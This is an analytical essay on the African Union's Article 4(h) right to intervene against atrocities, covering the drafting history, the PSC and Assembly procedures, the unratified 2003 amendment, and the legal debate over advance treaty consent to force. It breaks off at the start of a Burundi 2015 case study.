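# Article 4(h) of the African Union's Constitutive Act: consent to intervention given in advance by treaty

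## What Article 4(h) says and how a decision to intervene is made

The African Union is an organisation of 55 African states. Heads of state adopted its founding treaty, the Constitutive Act, in July 2000, and it took effect in May 2001. Article 4 lists the Union's principles, most of which are common in treaties of this kind, such as sovereign equality, respect for borders and the peaceful settlement of disputes. Item (h) is unusual because it establishes "the right of the Union to intervene in a Member State" in "grave circumstances", which it limits to war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. The Assembly, made up of the Union's heads of state and government, decides whether to intervene. The wording does not require the agreement of the government concerned.

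The Assembly has never authorised the use of force under Article 4(h). The Union's Peace and Security Council (PSC), a standing body of fifteen member states that deals with conflicts, has invoked the clause once as a military threat, against Burundi in December 2015. Any organ of the Union can invoke the clause, which means citing it as a legal basis or a threat, but the power to authorise an intervention, which means deciding that it will take place, lies with the Assembly. Lawyers have given the clause far more attention than the Union has. Tladi, in *Intervention in Response to Atrocities*, counts it among the most discussed provisions of the Act and quotes the legal scholar Tiyanjana Maluwa, who ranks it as the most significant contribution African states have recently made to international law.

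States agree to all this when they join. Burundi ratified the Act on 28 February 2001 (African Union, *List of Countries Which Have Signed, Ratified/Acceded to the Constitutive Act*, 2017), more than fourteen years before the PSC invoked the clause against it. According to Svicevic's *Re-assessing the (Continued) Need for UN Security Council Authorisation of Regional Enforcement* (2020), no member entered a reservation, the formal statement by which a state exempts itself from part of a treaty. This is advance consent, in which a state accepts by treaty, before any crisis, that others may later act on its territory. The more usual kind is ad hoc consent, which a government gives for one particular operation at the time it takes place.

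### From non-interference to a right to intervene

The 1963 Charter of the Organisation of African Unity (OAU), which the Union replaced, took the opposite approach and committed members to stay out of one another's internal affairs. Kuwali points out in *The end of humanitarian intervention* that African states had traditionally opposed intervention as a form of imperialism. Governments that had just got rid of colonial rule had good reason to oppose it, but the principle of non-intervention also protected rulers who killed their own people.

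The closest thing to a drafter's account is *The right of intervention under the African Union's Constitutive Act* (2003) by Ben Kioko, the Union's legal adviser at the time. He wrote in a personal capacity and after the event, so his article is the testimony of a well-placed official and not a substitute for a negotiating record. According to Kioko, the heads of state put a right of armed intervention into the Act because the OAU had failed to stop the atrocities of Idi Amin in Uganda and Jean-Bédel Bokassa in the Central African Republic in the 1970s, and the Rwandan genocide of 1994.

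Kioko also writes that under the old rule, the OAU could act only if the parties to a conflict agreed. Several low-level internal wars never reached its conflict-management body because the government concerned said it had things under control and saw no need for a regional discussion. Consent could also fail for smaller reasons. The OAU once sent a team to negotiate with armed factions in Somalia but had to recall it from Nairobi after a faction leader learned that the organisation's assistant secretary-general was a Somali who had held high office in the country's former government.

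Some of the sharpest criticism came from presidents whose countries had suffered. In July 1986 Yoweri Museveni of Uganda told other heads of state that three quarters of a million Ugandans had died in twenty years at the hands of governments that should have protected them, while most of Africa kept quiet in the name of non-interference. Isaias Afwerki of Eritrea made much the same charge in Cairo in 1993. The OAU had set up a committee in 1979 to review its Charter, but NYU Law's *Introduction to the Norms and Institutions of the African Union* describes the committee's work as very slow and largely ignored by member states.

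The Rwandan genocide changed the argument about intervention. In 1998, at Ethiopia's suggestion, the OAU appointed a panel under Botswana's former president Ketumile Masire to investigate the genocide. Its report, *Rwanda: The Preventable Genocide*, came out in 2000, the same year as the Constitutive Act. The panel blamed Rwanda's neighbours, the UN and the OAU itself for neither calling the killing genocide nor stopping it.

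It is unclear which government first proposed Article 4(h); Kioko credits the heads of state collectively. The Union itself began as a project of Muammar Gaddafi, who at a summit in Sirte in September 1999 offered his colleagues a choice between a United States of Africa and a union of states on the Soviet pattern. They thought the continent was not ready for either and settled on the African Union as a compromise. Thabo Mbeki of South Africa described the disagreement as one between those who wanted to run and those who preferred to walk. The leaders did move quickly on intervention. According to Kioko, they wanted the new organisation to have the powers it would need if another genocide like Rwanda's ever threatened.

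The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) had already written a right of intervention into a protocol in 1999, as Svicevic notes. Kioko overlooks this in calling the Act the only treaty that provides for such a right. The Act also keeps the older principle of non-interference, since Article 4(g) forbids interference "by any Member State in the internal affairs of another". Only the Union holds the right in Article 4(h), so a government that sends troops into a neighbouring country cannot claim it.

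### The UN rules in the background

All the Union's members except the Sahrawi Republic also belong to the United Nations, whose Charter, in Article 2(4), bans states from threatening or using force against one another. Tladi gives the Charter's two exceptions as self-defence and a decision of the UN Security Council. Under Article 53, the Security Council may use regional organisations such as the African Union for enforcement, which here means coercive military action, but they may not take such action without its authorisation.

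Lawyers generally regard the ban on the use of force as a peremptory norm, or *jus cogens*, which is a basic rule that states cannot set aside by agreement. A treaty that conflicts with such a norm is void. The Constitutive Act does not require the Union to ask the Security Council for authorisation before it intervenes. The main legal dispute over Article 4(h) is whether consent given in advance can make up for the lack of that authorisation.

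### From the Commission's report to the troops

The Act names the crimes that permit intervention and the body that decides whether to intervene. Most of the remaining rules are in the African Union's *Protocol Relating to the Establishment of the Peace and Security Council*, which the heads of state adopted in July 2002 and which took effect in December 2003.

A case would normally start with the AU Commission, the Union's permanent staff. Its chairperson must bring to the PSC any matter that he or she believes may threaten peace on the continent, and has an early-warning centre, the Situation Room, to help identify such matters. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, a separate human-rights body, must also pass on relevant information. Member states can propose agenda items as well, and no state may oppose the inclusion of one. Under the Protocol, a government can therefore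 no longer keep its war off the agenda by declaring it under control, as it could under the OAU, though it can still make that claim during the discussion.

The PSC then considers whether to recommend an intervention. Ten of its members serve for two years and five for three. Each has one vote, and none has a veto. They first seek consensus. If they cannot reach it, a recommendation needs two-thirds of the members voting. Ten members make a quorum, so if only ten attend and all of them vote, seven votes are enough to pass a recommendation.

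Article 7(1)(e) of the Protocol then allows the PSC to recommend intervention over the three crimes "as defined in relevant international conventions and instruments". The PSC must therefore use existing legal definitions and cannot create its own definition of genocide for a particular case. The Protocol assigns no court or panel to establish the facts and sets no standard of proof, so a group of governments weighs the evidence, relying largely on what the Commission gives them.

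Under Article 8(9), a PSC member that is a party to the conflict may present its case but must then withdraw, and it takes no part in the discussion or the decision. States outside the PSC have no vote there.

The PSC can only recommend intervention. Under Article 7(1) of the Act, the Assembly decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority of the member states, which is 37 of the 55. On the plain wording, an abstention or absence therefore has the same effect as a vote against. Svicevic puts the minimum at 23 votes, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that counts all member states and not just those present.

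The Assembly also has no equivalent of Article 8(9). The government whose conduct is at issue can lobby other members, speak in the debate and vote, and its objection alone is enough to prevent a consensus and force a vote. The Act bars governments that took power by unconstitutional means from the Union's activities, but this rule doesn't exclude an elected president who orders a massacre from the decision on how to respond.

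Acting quickly can also be difficult, because the Act obliges the Assembly to meet only once a year. An extraordinary session needs the approval of two-thirds of the members, so in a fast-moving crisis the supporters of an intervention might have to assemble that majority twice, once to hold the meeting and again to approve the intervention. As Svicevic points out, the Assembly may delegate any of its powers to another organ. It could in principle hand this decision to the PSC, although the Protocol leaves it with the Assembly.

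The Union has no army of its own, so even after a favourable vote it would need troops from its members. Article 13 of the Protocol provides for an African Standby Force, made up of national contingents that wait in their home countries until the Union calls for them. Once the Assembly has authorised an intervention and the Commission has requested the contingents, contributing states must release them "immediately". The chairperson of the Commission appoints a special representative and a force commander, and the PSC approves the detailed tasks. Other members must also help, for instance by granting rights of passage through their territory.

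States that contribute contingents have a strong duty, on paper, to release them, but members in general are only obliged to "take steps" towards setting contingents up. The financial terms are another obstacle. The Union can charge its members for an operation in proportion to their regular dues, but it may ask the troop contributors to cover their own costs for the first three months and then take up to six months to refund them. In that case, a poor country would have to lend the Union money to send its soldiers against another member's army. Where necessary, the Union can turn to the UN for funds, logistics and military support, which involves the Security Council again even if nobody has asked it for legal authority.

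### When a government asks for help

Article 4(j) of the Act gives member states the right "to request intervention from the Union in order to restore peace and security". A state can make this request even if there are no war crimes or genocide. Its consent is ad hoc, because the government asks for a specific operation when the need arises. Svicevic describes the provision as codifying intervention by invitation, which international law recognised long before the Union existed.

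Even an invited intervention formally requires a decision by the Assembly of heads of state. Under Article 7(1)(f) of the Protocol, the PSC approves the practical arrangements for an Article 4(j) operation "following a decision by the Assembly". But Article 7(1)(c) lets the PSC authorise peace support missions without the Assembly. A government willing to receive foreign troops can therefore get them through a much shorter procedure, and the Union has little reason to use Article 4(h) when the host agrees.

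This leaves Article 4(h) for cases in which the government refuses or there is no functioning government to ask. Often the government will refuse because its own forces are doing the killing. The treaty's most demanding procedure applies where delay does the most harm, and some of the heads of state who must vote will be wondering whether the Union might one day intervene in their own countries.

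### The amendment of 2003

Within months of the Union's launch in July 2002, its members were negotiating over wider grounds for intervention. Libya had proposed that the Union should also be able to intervene in response to unrest or external aggression. In a memorandum, it justified this by the need to protect the sovereignty and territorial integrity of the continent and of each member state. Kioko infers from this that Libya had outside attacks in mind and did not want to prop up unpopular regimes. Many delegations objected that the proposal was premature and that the common defence system foreseen in the Act would deal with aggression anyway. Many others thought the existing threshold too high, because it excluded situations that endangered the peace of a country or region without amounting to one of the three crimes.

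The African Union (2003) adopted an amendment to Article 4(h) in Addis Ababa in February and again in Maputo in July. It would add "a serious threat to legitimate order" to the list of grave circumstances and write the PSC's recommendation into the article. The original clause does not mention the PSC, which did not yet exist in 2000, and does not prevent the Assembly from acting on its own initiative.

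The new trigger fits poorly with the old ones. War crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity are defined in treaties and have a body of case law, but "legitimate order" has no such definition or case law, and the amendment does not define it. The amendment also changes who is protected, since the three crimes are committed against people, often by their own government, whereas a threat to legitimate order is most naturally a threat to the government. A president facing a rebellion, or just very large demonstrations, could argue that the phrase applies. Kioko's defence of Libya's motives does not remove this worry, because the final wording dropped the reference to external aggression and kept the part about domestic order.

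The amendment is not in force. It needs ratification by two-thirds of the member states. In the African Union's *Decision on the Amendments to the Constitutive Act*, the Assembly appealed to all members to ratify quickly, but they did not. A status sheet attached to the French text, the African Union's *Protocole sur les amendements à l'Acte constitutif de l'Union africaine*, shows 45 signatures but only 23 ratifications on 23 February 2009, when the Union had 53 members and the amendment needed 36 ratifications. Libya, Rwanda, South Africa and Burundi had ratified. Sudan and Nigeria had signed without ratifying, and Ethiopia, the Union's host, had not signed.

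In mid-2026 the African Union's register, *OAU/AU Treaties, Conventions, Protocols & Charters*, still listed no date of entry into force for the amendment, so it must have fewer than the 37 ratifications required with 55 member states. A copy of the amendment on a University of Oslo website contradicts the register, giving the date as April 2012.

The delay may have causes other than opposition to the new trigger. AU treaties often stall. The African Union's *Progress Report of the Ministerial Committee on the Challenges of Ratification* (2025) found that 25 out of 65 had yet to enter into force, and attributed this to practical causes such as missing translations and a shortage of technical staff. The amendment would also make other changes, including making Kiswahili an official language and deleting Article 31 of the Act, which lets a member leave the Union on a year's notice. A government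 that wants to keep the right to leave has a reason not to ratify, whatever it thinks of Article 4(h). That right matters to Article 4(h) because leaving is the only clear way the Act gives a member to withdraw its advance consent.

Still, the same governments brought the Constitutive Act into force in under eleven months and the PSC Protocol in about seventeen. The amendment has been pending for more than two decades, which suggests that few of them are in a hurry. But they have not disowned its wording. They repeated it, including "legitimate order", in the preamble to the African Union's *Protocol on Amendments to the Protocol on the Statute* (2014), a treaty on the planned African Court of Justice and Human Rights that is also not in force.

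### What counts as intervening

The central term in Article 4(h), "intervention", has no definition. It is missing from the lists of defined terms in Article 1 of the African Union's Constitutive Act and at the start of the PSC Protocol.

Most writers take "intervention" in Article 4(h) to mean military force, and the texts give them good reason to. Svicevic cites Martin Kunschak's argument that Article 4(h) must cover something other than political and economic sanctions, because the Act deals with those separately in Article 23(2). Kunschak also argues from the Protocol, which makes the African Standby Force responsible for carrying out interventions. Kioko's account of what the heads of state had in mind supports the same reading.

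The Assembly has used the clause more loosely. Hissène Habré ruled Chad from 1982 to 1990 and then fled to Senegal. Survivors of his prisons accused him of torture and crimes against humanity, and Belgium asked Senegal to extradite him. Senegal referred the case to the African Union. At a summit in Banjul in July 2006, the Assembly found that Habré's alleged crimes fell within the Union's competence, citing Article 4(h) and two other provisions of the Act, and gave Senegal a mandate to try him "on behalf of Africa". A special court in Dakar convicted him in May 2016 and sentenced him to life imprisonment.

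So the Assembly invoked Article 4(h) nine years before the PSC did, and it did so for a criminal trial. The decision can be read in two ways. The Assembly may have regarded the trial as a form of intervention, in which case the clause also covers courts, and perhaps inquiries and other civilian measures that do not require a standby force. Or it may have cited Article 4(h) only for its list of crimes, as evidence that the Union had a legitimate interest in the case. The second reading is safer, because Senegal had brought the matter to the Union of its own accord and Chad had already waived Habré's immunity, so the Assembly did not have to override any government's refusal.

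## Whether consent given in advance can make the use of force lawful

Suppose that a state ratified the Constitutive Act in 2001 and that, twenty-five years later, its army is massacring civilians in a rebellious province. The Assembly votes to intervene under Article 4(h). On the same day, the president writes to the Union that its troops are not welcome and that the army will fire on them. The Security Council has taken no decision. The Union is using a right that the state granted if the consent given in 2001 still counts, but it is attacking one of its own members if the president's refusal counts instead.

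No court has had to choose between the two answers, so lawyers argue the point from the UN Charter, the general law of consent and a few cases about other kinds of foreign troops.

### Ratification as consent

The simplest argument for the Union is that a state cannot complain of something it has agreed to. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans force against a state's territorial integrity or political independence, and Amvane (2015), in *Intervention pursuant to article 4(h) of the Constitutive Act*, reasons that this ban no longer applies when the state consents. The Union's members consented when they ratified the Act. *Reflections on the African Union's Right to Intervene* (Dyani-Mhango, 2012) records a similar argument from 2002, in which Ademola Abass and Mashood Baderin wrote that members had contracted out of the principle of non-intervention and conceded "a quantum of their legal and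 political sovereignty" to the Union. On this view, the Union does not need the Security Council's authorisation for such an intervention, because Article 53 of the Charter deals with enforcement, and an operation that a state has accepted is not enforcement against it.

Ratification also meets the usual tests of valid consent better than many invitations do. According to *Intervention by Invitation* (Perišić, 2019), a competent authority must give consent freely, clearly and before the operation begins. An invitation made during a civil war often fails one of these tests, because two rivals both claim to be the government or because the invitation comes after the troops have arrived. A state that ratified the Act did so through its normal treaty procedures, knowing what the text said.

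Perišić warns that consent in a treaty does not authorise every future intervention. Under the UN General Assembly's 1974 Definition of Aggression, a state commits aggression if it uses troops stationed abroad in ways that the host's agreement does not allow. Perišić treats the Union and the UN as exceptional because their members gave the power to an organisation, not to another state. But the Union's power covers only three crimes, so the president in the example might do better to dispute the facts than the consent. If the army is fighting rebels and not committing crimes against humanity, the promise of 2001 does not cover the intervention. When Dyani-Mhango wrote, the Union had no working court that could interpret Article 4(h) or review a decision to intervene, so the Assembly was left to judge the limits of its own authority.

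The comparison with the UN strengthens the case for advance consent. Every UN member has accepted that the Security Council may use force against it without seeking its consent again. If states can bind themselves in this way to the decisions of the Council's fifteen members, they can arguably do the same with the African Union's Assembly.

Johnston (2022), in *The impact of the coexistence of multiple norms from different sources*, replies that the Security Council's power does not rest on consent. Iraq in 1991 and Libya in 2011 did not agree to the military action against them, yet the lawfulness of force that the Council had authorised was never in doubt. A UN peacekeeping force, which does depend on the host's agreement, left Egypt quickly in 1967 once Egypt withdrew its consent. In Johnston's view, the Council can override a government because the ban on force has never covered force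 that the Council lawfully authorises. The Union can rely on this explanation only if the ban also excludes force authorised by its Assembly.

### How a state can consent to what no treaty may permit

The ban on force is a peremptory norm, so states cannot agree to set it aside. Taken literally, this should rule out every kind of consent, including a government's request for immediate military help.

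The International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, addressed consent in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Under Article 20, a state's valid consent removes the wrongfulness of another state's act, as long as the act stays within the limits of the consent. Under Article 26, this defence does not apply to breaches of a peremptory norm. In *Some aspects about the legality of treaty-based interventions by regional organisations*, Mageste Castelar Campos (2020) relies on Article 20 to find such interventions lawful under the law of responsibility if the affected state's consent is valid, but Article 26 seems to rule out that defence.

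Governments sometimes invite foreign troops, and other states mostly accept it. France sent forces to Mali in 2013 at the request of the interim president, and Iraq asked for the American-led campaign against Islamic State in 2014. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice described intervention as "allowable at the request of the government of a State". The International Law Association's *Use of Force* (2022), an interim report by a committee of specialists, calls it uncontested that consent can be a valid legal basis for military operations abroad.

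The usual solution to the puzzle is to read the ban as covering only force used without consent. Borrowing a bicycle with the owner's permission is not theft, so the borrower needs no excuse. In the same way, force that a state accepts on its own territory is not force against that state, so there is no breach to excuse and Article 26 does not apply. Kritsiotis, Corten and Fox (2023) report in *Principle and Practice of Armed Intervention and Consent* that the United Kingdom took this position on its operations against Islamic State, saying that the ban does not apply when the state concerned requests or consents to the action. They also describe the theory behind this as unsettled, since some lawyers still see consent as a justification for a breach, or merely as an excuse.

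James Crawford, who led the Commission's work on responsibility, wrote in 1999 that some peremptory norms contain an "intrinsic" element of consent. He added that a state may consent to a use of force in a way that applies Article 2(4), but not in a way that removes the rule altogether from its relations with another state.

Butchard, in *Territorial Integrity, Political Independence, and Consent*, objects that Crawford never explains where in Article 2(4) the consent comes from or where the line between the two kinds of consent lies. Butchard proposes dividing the article in two. Territorial integrity and political independence belong to the state, so the state can allow others to encroach on them. But Article 2(4) also bans force inconsistent with the purposes of the United Nations, and no single state can waive that ban. A government could not, for example, validly invite a neighbour to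 help it carry out a massacre. An operation to stop a massacre is much easier to reconcile with those purposes, but it is not automatically consistent with them, because Butchard also regards unilateral force without UN approval as undermining them.

### Whether this covers a promise made years earlier

Johnston accepts the reply for ad hoc consent but rejects it for advance consent. Johnston argues that agreeing to one operation already differs only slightly from excluding the ban altogether, and that the difference would disappear if a state could agree to any number of future interventions in unspecified circumstances. A group of states could then sign a treaty that replaced the ban among themselves with their own rules, which is what a peremptory norm is supposed to prevent. Johnston concludes that such a treaty would be void and that states can consent to force only case by case.

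Olivier Corten, one of the main authorities on the use of force, reaches the same conclusion as Johnston. Théodore Christakis and Karine Bannelier allow a treaty to provide a framework for intervention, but the intervening state must still ask for consent at the time. A 2011 resolution of the Institut de droit international, an association of international lawyers, likewise requires a fresh request in each case, even if a treaty provides for military assistance. The resolution applies only to unrest below the level of civil war, so it would not cover many of the situations for which the Union wrote Article 4(h).

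Article 4(h) is in some ways less open-ended than the treaties that worry Johnston. It covers only three crimes and requires a vote of the Assembly, and the ban on force still governs relations between members. A defender could fairly say that the clause makes one narrow exception to that ban. But it has no end date and does not limit the number, size or length of operations, and once a state has ratified, the Union can intervene without asking for its agreement again.

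Johnston takes a more practical objection from the legal scholar Helmersen, and it is harder to answer. The ban on force exists to prevent wars between states. A government is unlikely to shoot at foreign troops it has just invited, but it may well shoot at troops sent under a treaty from 2001. Corten writes in *Intervention by Invitation* that consent moves a situation out of the use of force and into friendly relations. That would be a strange description of the operation in the example, however carefully the drafters had limited the clause.

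There is also very little practice to support advance consent. Corten finds that clauses in which a state gives another state a right to intervene against it have practically disappeared, and that states do not cite treaties to justify intervening against a government's present will. Erika de Wet's 2020 article examines whether force based on advance consent violates Article 2(4). The University of Graz's notice of the article, *Neuer Aufsatz von Univ. Prof. de Wet*, singles out only two "pro-invasion clauses" in regional security treaties, Article 4(h) and Article 25 of the 1999 ECOWAS protocol. Both clauses come from one continent, so they are a narrow basis for a general rule.

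### The Security Council's priority

Lawyers who reject the argument from ratification regard an intervention over a government's objection as enforcement, which requires Security Council authorisation under Article 53 of the Charter. Under Article 103, members' Charter obligations prevail over their obligations under any other treaty, including the Constitutive Act. Tladi names Olivier Corten and Vaios Koutroulis among those who doubt that Article 4(h) achieves what its supporters claim.

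The meaning of "enforcement" has narrowed since 1945. The Organization of American States imposed economic measures on the Dominican Republic in 1960 and on Cuba in 1962. The Soviet Union argued that such measures needed the Security Council's approval, but the view prevailed that Article 53 does not cover non-military measures. When ECOWAS imposed an embargo on Sierra Leone in 1997, it asked the Council to make the embargo universal and did not ask for permission. The International Court of Justice held in 1962 that peacekeeping with the host's consent is not enforcement either.

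The Union can suspend a member state, impose sanctions on it or, with that state's consent, send peacekeepers, all without the Security Council's authorisation. According to Amvane, an Article 4(h) operation does need that authorisation, because it is military and the government has not asked for it. The same operation would not need it if the government had requested the intervention under Article 4(j).

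A supporter of advance consent can reply that the state agreed in 2001, so the operation is not enforcement. This assumes the point in dispute, but the argument from Article 103 has a similar weakness. Johnston writes that UN members who use force against one another under another treaty would still be breaking Article 2(4), which that treaty cannot set aside. That follows only if advance consent does not take the operation outside Article 2(4). If it does, the two treaties do not conflict and Article 103 does not apply.

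Article 103 gives the authorisation requirement in Article 53 priority over the Constitutive Act, whether or not that requirement is peremptory. Amvane argues that nobody has shown it to be peremptory, even if Article 2(4) is. That may well be right, but the requirement still binds the Union.

The evidence is mixed on whether the governments that wrote the Act intended to bypass the Security Council. Tiyanjana Maluwa, who was the organisation's counsel when it drafted the Act, says the debates did not address what Article 4(h) meant for prior authorisation under Article 53. Kioko, however, recalls that people asked whether the Union could intervene other than through the Security Council, and that the meeting dismissed their questions "out of hand". He attributes this to frustration with the slow reform of the international order and with the world's tendency to attend to other regions first.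 Neither account shows that the leaders worked out a legal theory of consent.

### Approval afterwards, or by silence

The Union stated its own position in 2005 in the Ezulwini Consensus, which set out Africa's common view on UN reform. According to Amvane, the Union complained there that the General Assembly and the Security Council are often far from the scenes of conflict. It nevertheless accepted that regional organisations should intervene with the Council's approval, and added that in urgent cases the Council could give this approval "after the fact".

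The concession matters more than the last point, which writers who want to free the Union from the Security Council tend to stress. If ratification were enough to make an intervention lawful, the Union would not need the Council's approval before or after it. The Union's members had an obvious opportunity to say so five years after adopting Article 4(h), but instead they asked for more flexibility about when approval is given.

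Relying on later approval would also mean sending troops in without knowing whether their operation was lawful. If the Security Council never approved it, the states that sent them would have no authorisation to cite. In the example, the president's lawyers could call the operation aggression from the first day, and the Union could reply only that it hoped the Council would approve it.

Amvane goes further than the Ezulwini Consensus, arguing that the Union must ask for authorisation but may act without it if the Security Council is deadlocked while the crimes continue. If the Council expressly refuses, the Union must comply. Amvane argues that the UN has often adapted the Charter to circumstances. During the Suez crisis of 1956, Britain and France could veto any Security Council decision, so the General Assembly created a peacekeeping force under a procedure it had adopted in 1950. Nobody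 today would invoke the Charter's provisions against "enemy states" to attack Germany or Japan. Amvane also cites a UN Secretary-General's question about whether a coalition ready to defend the Tutsi in Rwanda in 1994 should have stood aside if it had not received prompt authorisation.

The distinction between deadlock and refusal is weak as a legal argument. The Security Council normally refuses an operation by failing to adopt a resolution that would allow it, rather than by passing one that forbids it. A veto is one cause of that failure. Amvane's exception for deadlock would therefore remove the veto in most of the cases where a permanent member was likely to use it. The Suez precedent also gives the exception little support, because the consent of the parties was one of that force's basic principles.

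Tladi proposes a compromise in which the Security Council's endorsement would remain necessary but would be presumed whenever the Assembly had authorised an intervention, unless the Council decided otherwise. The veto could then protect an intervention, because a single permanent member that supported the Union could block a resolution condemning it. Tladi recognises that Article 53 seems to call for a positive decision, but points out that practice has overridden the Charter's text before. Under that text, a permanent member's abstention should defeat a resolution, but states have accepted that in practice it does not.

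Johnston's work suggests why the comparison with abstentions may not hold. States have changed the Security Council's procedures through silent acceptance several times, for example when Russia took over the Soviet Union's seat in 1991. They could do so because the details of how the Council votes are not part of the peremptory norm. The rule on who may authorise force is part of that norm, so Johnston would require clear acceptance by a very large majority of states to change it.

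There is little sign of such acceptance. Johnston looked at a set of statements that governments made at the UN in 2021. All those that mentioned collective security as a limit on the ban on force referred either to the Security Council or to the chapter of the Charter that sets out its powers. They included statements by Brazil, China, France, Russia and Tunisia, which is a member of the African Union. Tladi also says that states would have to accept the new rule as peremptory, and is not at all certain that the law has reached this point. There has been no Article 4(h) operation for other states to accept or reject.

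### A right or a duty

Dyani-Mhango argues that the Union has a legal duty to intervene against the three crimes, and bases this on the Act and the bodies that the Union created to carry it out. The word "right" suggests that the heads of state may choose not to act against a genocide. If they had a duty, their failure to act could have legal consequences. Nsongurua Udombana, whom Dyani-Mhango cites, calls the word "right" a misnomer here, because human-rights law exists to benefit individuals and imposes duties on states.

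The moral case for a duty to intervene is strong, but the text is against it. Article 4(h) uses the word "right", and nothing in the Act specifies how members must vote. In 2009, after nine years of argument, the members adopted the Kampala Convention, a treaty on people displaced within their own countries. They could have called intervention a duty there, but the Convention repeats the power to intervene almost word for word and again calls it a right.

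A duty to intervene would not make the use of force lawful, and it might worsen the Union's legal position. If Article 4(h) gives only a right, a government can comply with both the Constitutive Act and the UN Charter by keeping its soldiers at home. If it had a duty to send them and the Security Council had not approved, its obligations under the two treaties would conflict, and the Charter would prevail under Article 103. Dyani-Mhango holds that AU law requires intervention and that international law allows it, but the second claim does not follow from the first. The Union could have a real duty that required it only to ask the Security Council for authorisation, or to use every means short of force.

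### Taking consent back

The president's letter in the example raises a separate problem, because the state may be entitled to withdraw its consent to the use of force even if the ratification of 2001 validly gave that consent.

The leading case is *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 2005. Ugandan troops had been in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, at first without objection from its government. Kritsiotis, Corten and Fox (2023), in *Invitations to Intervene after the Cold War*, explain that the Court treated this early silence as consent and found that Congo had later withdrawn it. Uganda could not rely on a later arrangement for withdrawing its troops, because that arrangement did not give them permission to stay. The Court held that Congo could withdraw its consent at any time and "without further formalities being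 necessary". It also read the original consent as limited to particular places and objectives.

If this is a general rule, the president needs only to write the letter. The Constitutive Act suggests otherwise, because Article 31 keeps a state that is leaving the Union bound by its obligations throughout its year of notice. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also requires at least twelve months' notice to leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause but implicitly allows withdrawal. If the notice period also applies to consent to force, a government cannot escape Article 4(h) by leaving the Union once the killing has begun. The genocide in Rwanda lasted about a hundred days, much less than the notice period.

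Johnston doubts that the Court meant to lay down a rule for all cases. Congo had given its consent informally, by not objecting, so it made sense to let it withdraw informally too. A state that consented by ratifying a treaty might have to follow the treaty's procedure to withdraw. This is probably the Union's best argument on withdrawal, and the judgment does not exclude it.

Crawford argued in the International Law Commission's discussions that if a state consents in advance and then withdraws its consent, force becomes wrongful even if the withdrawal was ill-advised. He did not think a state could waive its right to withdraw. Yoram Dinstein, an authority on the law of war, writes that withdrawal "pulls the rug" from under the legality of the foreign presence. On this view, Article 31 would still govern membership. The state would owe its dues for the rest of the year, and the Union could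 impose sanctions on it for breaking its promises, but nobody could use force to make it keep its promise to accept foreign soldiers.

Under Crawford's rule, a government that is doing the killing could cancel its consent by saying no, so Article 4(h) would add little to an ordinary invitation. The article would still be useful where a state has collapsed and nobody is left to withdraw consent, as in Somalia in the early 1990s. But the heads of state also had Idi Amin's Uganda in mind, and Amin would certainly have objected.

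### Who can say no

*Treaty-Based Intervention: Who Can Say No?*, a 1995 article by David Wippman, bases its answer on the difference between a state and its government. The state is the party to the treaty, and the government of the day normally speaks for it. But a government that represents only part of the population may not be entitled to cancel a commitment that protects the rest. This matters most in countries such as Cyprus, where treaties guaranteed a division of power between communities.

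For the Union, this argument is more promising than the claim that ratification settles the question. On this view, a state can withdraw its consent, but not every government may do so on its behalf. If the army in the example is slaughtering the people of one province, the president can hardly claim to be refusing help on their behalf.

Recent scholarship on intervention by invitation offers some support. Corten notes that one school of thought holds that a state consists of its territory and population as well as its government. Kritsiotis and colleagues describe a growing view that a government responsible for atrocities may lose the power to invite foreign troops. If so, such a government might also lose the power to refuse intervention.

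State practice does not go that far. Many governments condemned the crimes of Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria, but as Kritsiotis and colleagues point out, none explicitly said that it had lost the authority to invite Russia. They also cite Germany's evacuation of its nationals from Afghanistan in August 2021, for which Germany relied on the "continuous consent" of the government that the Taliban had just overthrown. Consent can evidently outlast the government that gave it if other states don't recognise the new rulers. The president in the example is harder to ignore, since every member of the Union still recognises him and he has a seat in the Assembly.

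The argument also gives too much weight to an accusation. A finding that a government has committed crimes against humanity would both trigger the power to intervene and cancel the government's right to object. Since the Union's rules leave this finding to other governments rather than a court, a majority could remove a member's right to object just by accusing it. Requiring a decision by independent judges or the Security Council would make the argument much safer, though a Security Council decision would also make it unnecessary.

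### The settled and the open points

Lawyers agree that a government can validly consent to a particular operation on its territory, and that the operation must stay within the terms of that consent. They also agree that a government's objection does not make an intervention unlawful if the Security Council has authorised it. In the example, a Council resolution would therefore end the legal argument about consent. Regional sanctions without military force need no such resolution.

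Without a resolution, the president has the better case, though not a certain one. The Union accepted the need for approval in a 2005 statement, and the main writers on advance consent largely require a government's agreement at the time force is used. But no judgment deals with a treaty like the Constitutive Act. It remains open whether consent to a narrowly drawn clause can remain valid after a later objection, whether the state must give a year's notice to withdraw it, and whether a government that is killing its own people can withdraw it at all.

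The International Law Association has been working on these questions since 2018. In its interim report, which covers both consent by treaty and ad hoc consent, the association's committee says that the conditions under which consent makes force lawful need closer study. The association extended the committee's mandate to 2026. The committee began under the title "Military Assistance on Request", which did not suit Article 4(h) because that clause applies without a request. The committee appears as "Military Action with Consent" in the association's *81st Biennial International Law Conference Athens 2024*.

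## Burundi, 2015 to 2016: the threat that was withdrawn

Burundi is a country of about eleven million people in Africa's Great Lakes region. Its civil war, fought largely between Hutu and Tutsi armed groups, began in 1993 and lasted more than a decade. The Arusha Agreement of 2000 helped end the war. It divided posts in the government and the security forces between Hutu and Tutsi and limited presidents to two terms (Wilén and Williams, *The African Union and coercive diplomacy*, 2018). The African Union was one of the agreement's guarantors.

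In April 2015 President Pierre Nkurunziza announced he would stand for a third term. Protests broke out in the capital, Bujumbura, and the government suppressed them, more violently after a failed coup in May. The Constitutional Court ruled that he could stand because voters had not elected him to his first term. Nkosazana Dlamini-Zuma, who chaired the AU Commission, said publicly that all other interpretations of the constitution and the Arusha Agreement ruled out a third term. The Union itself took no position. It had no rule on term limits, and a senior official told Wilén and Williams that the Commission had decided to concentrate on preventing violence.

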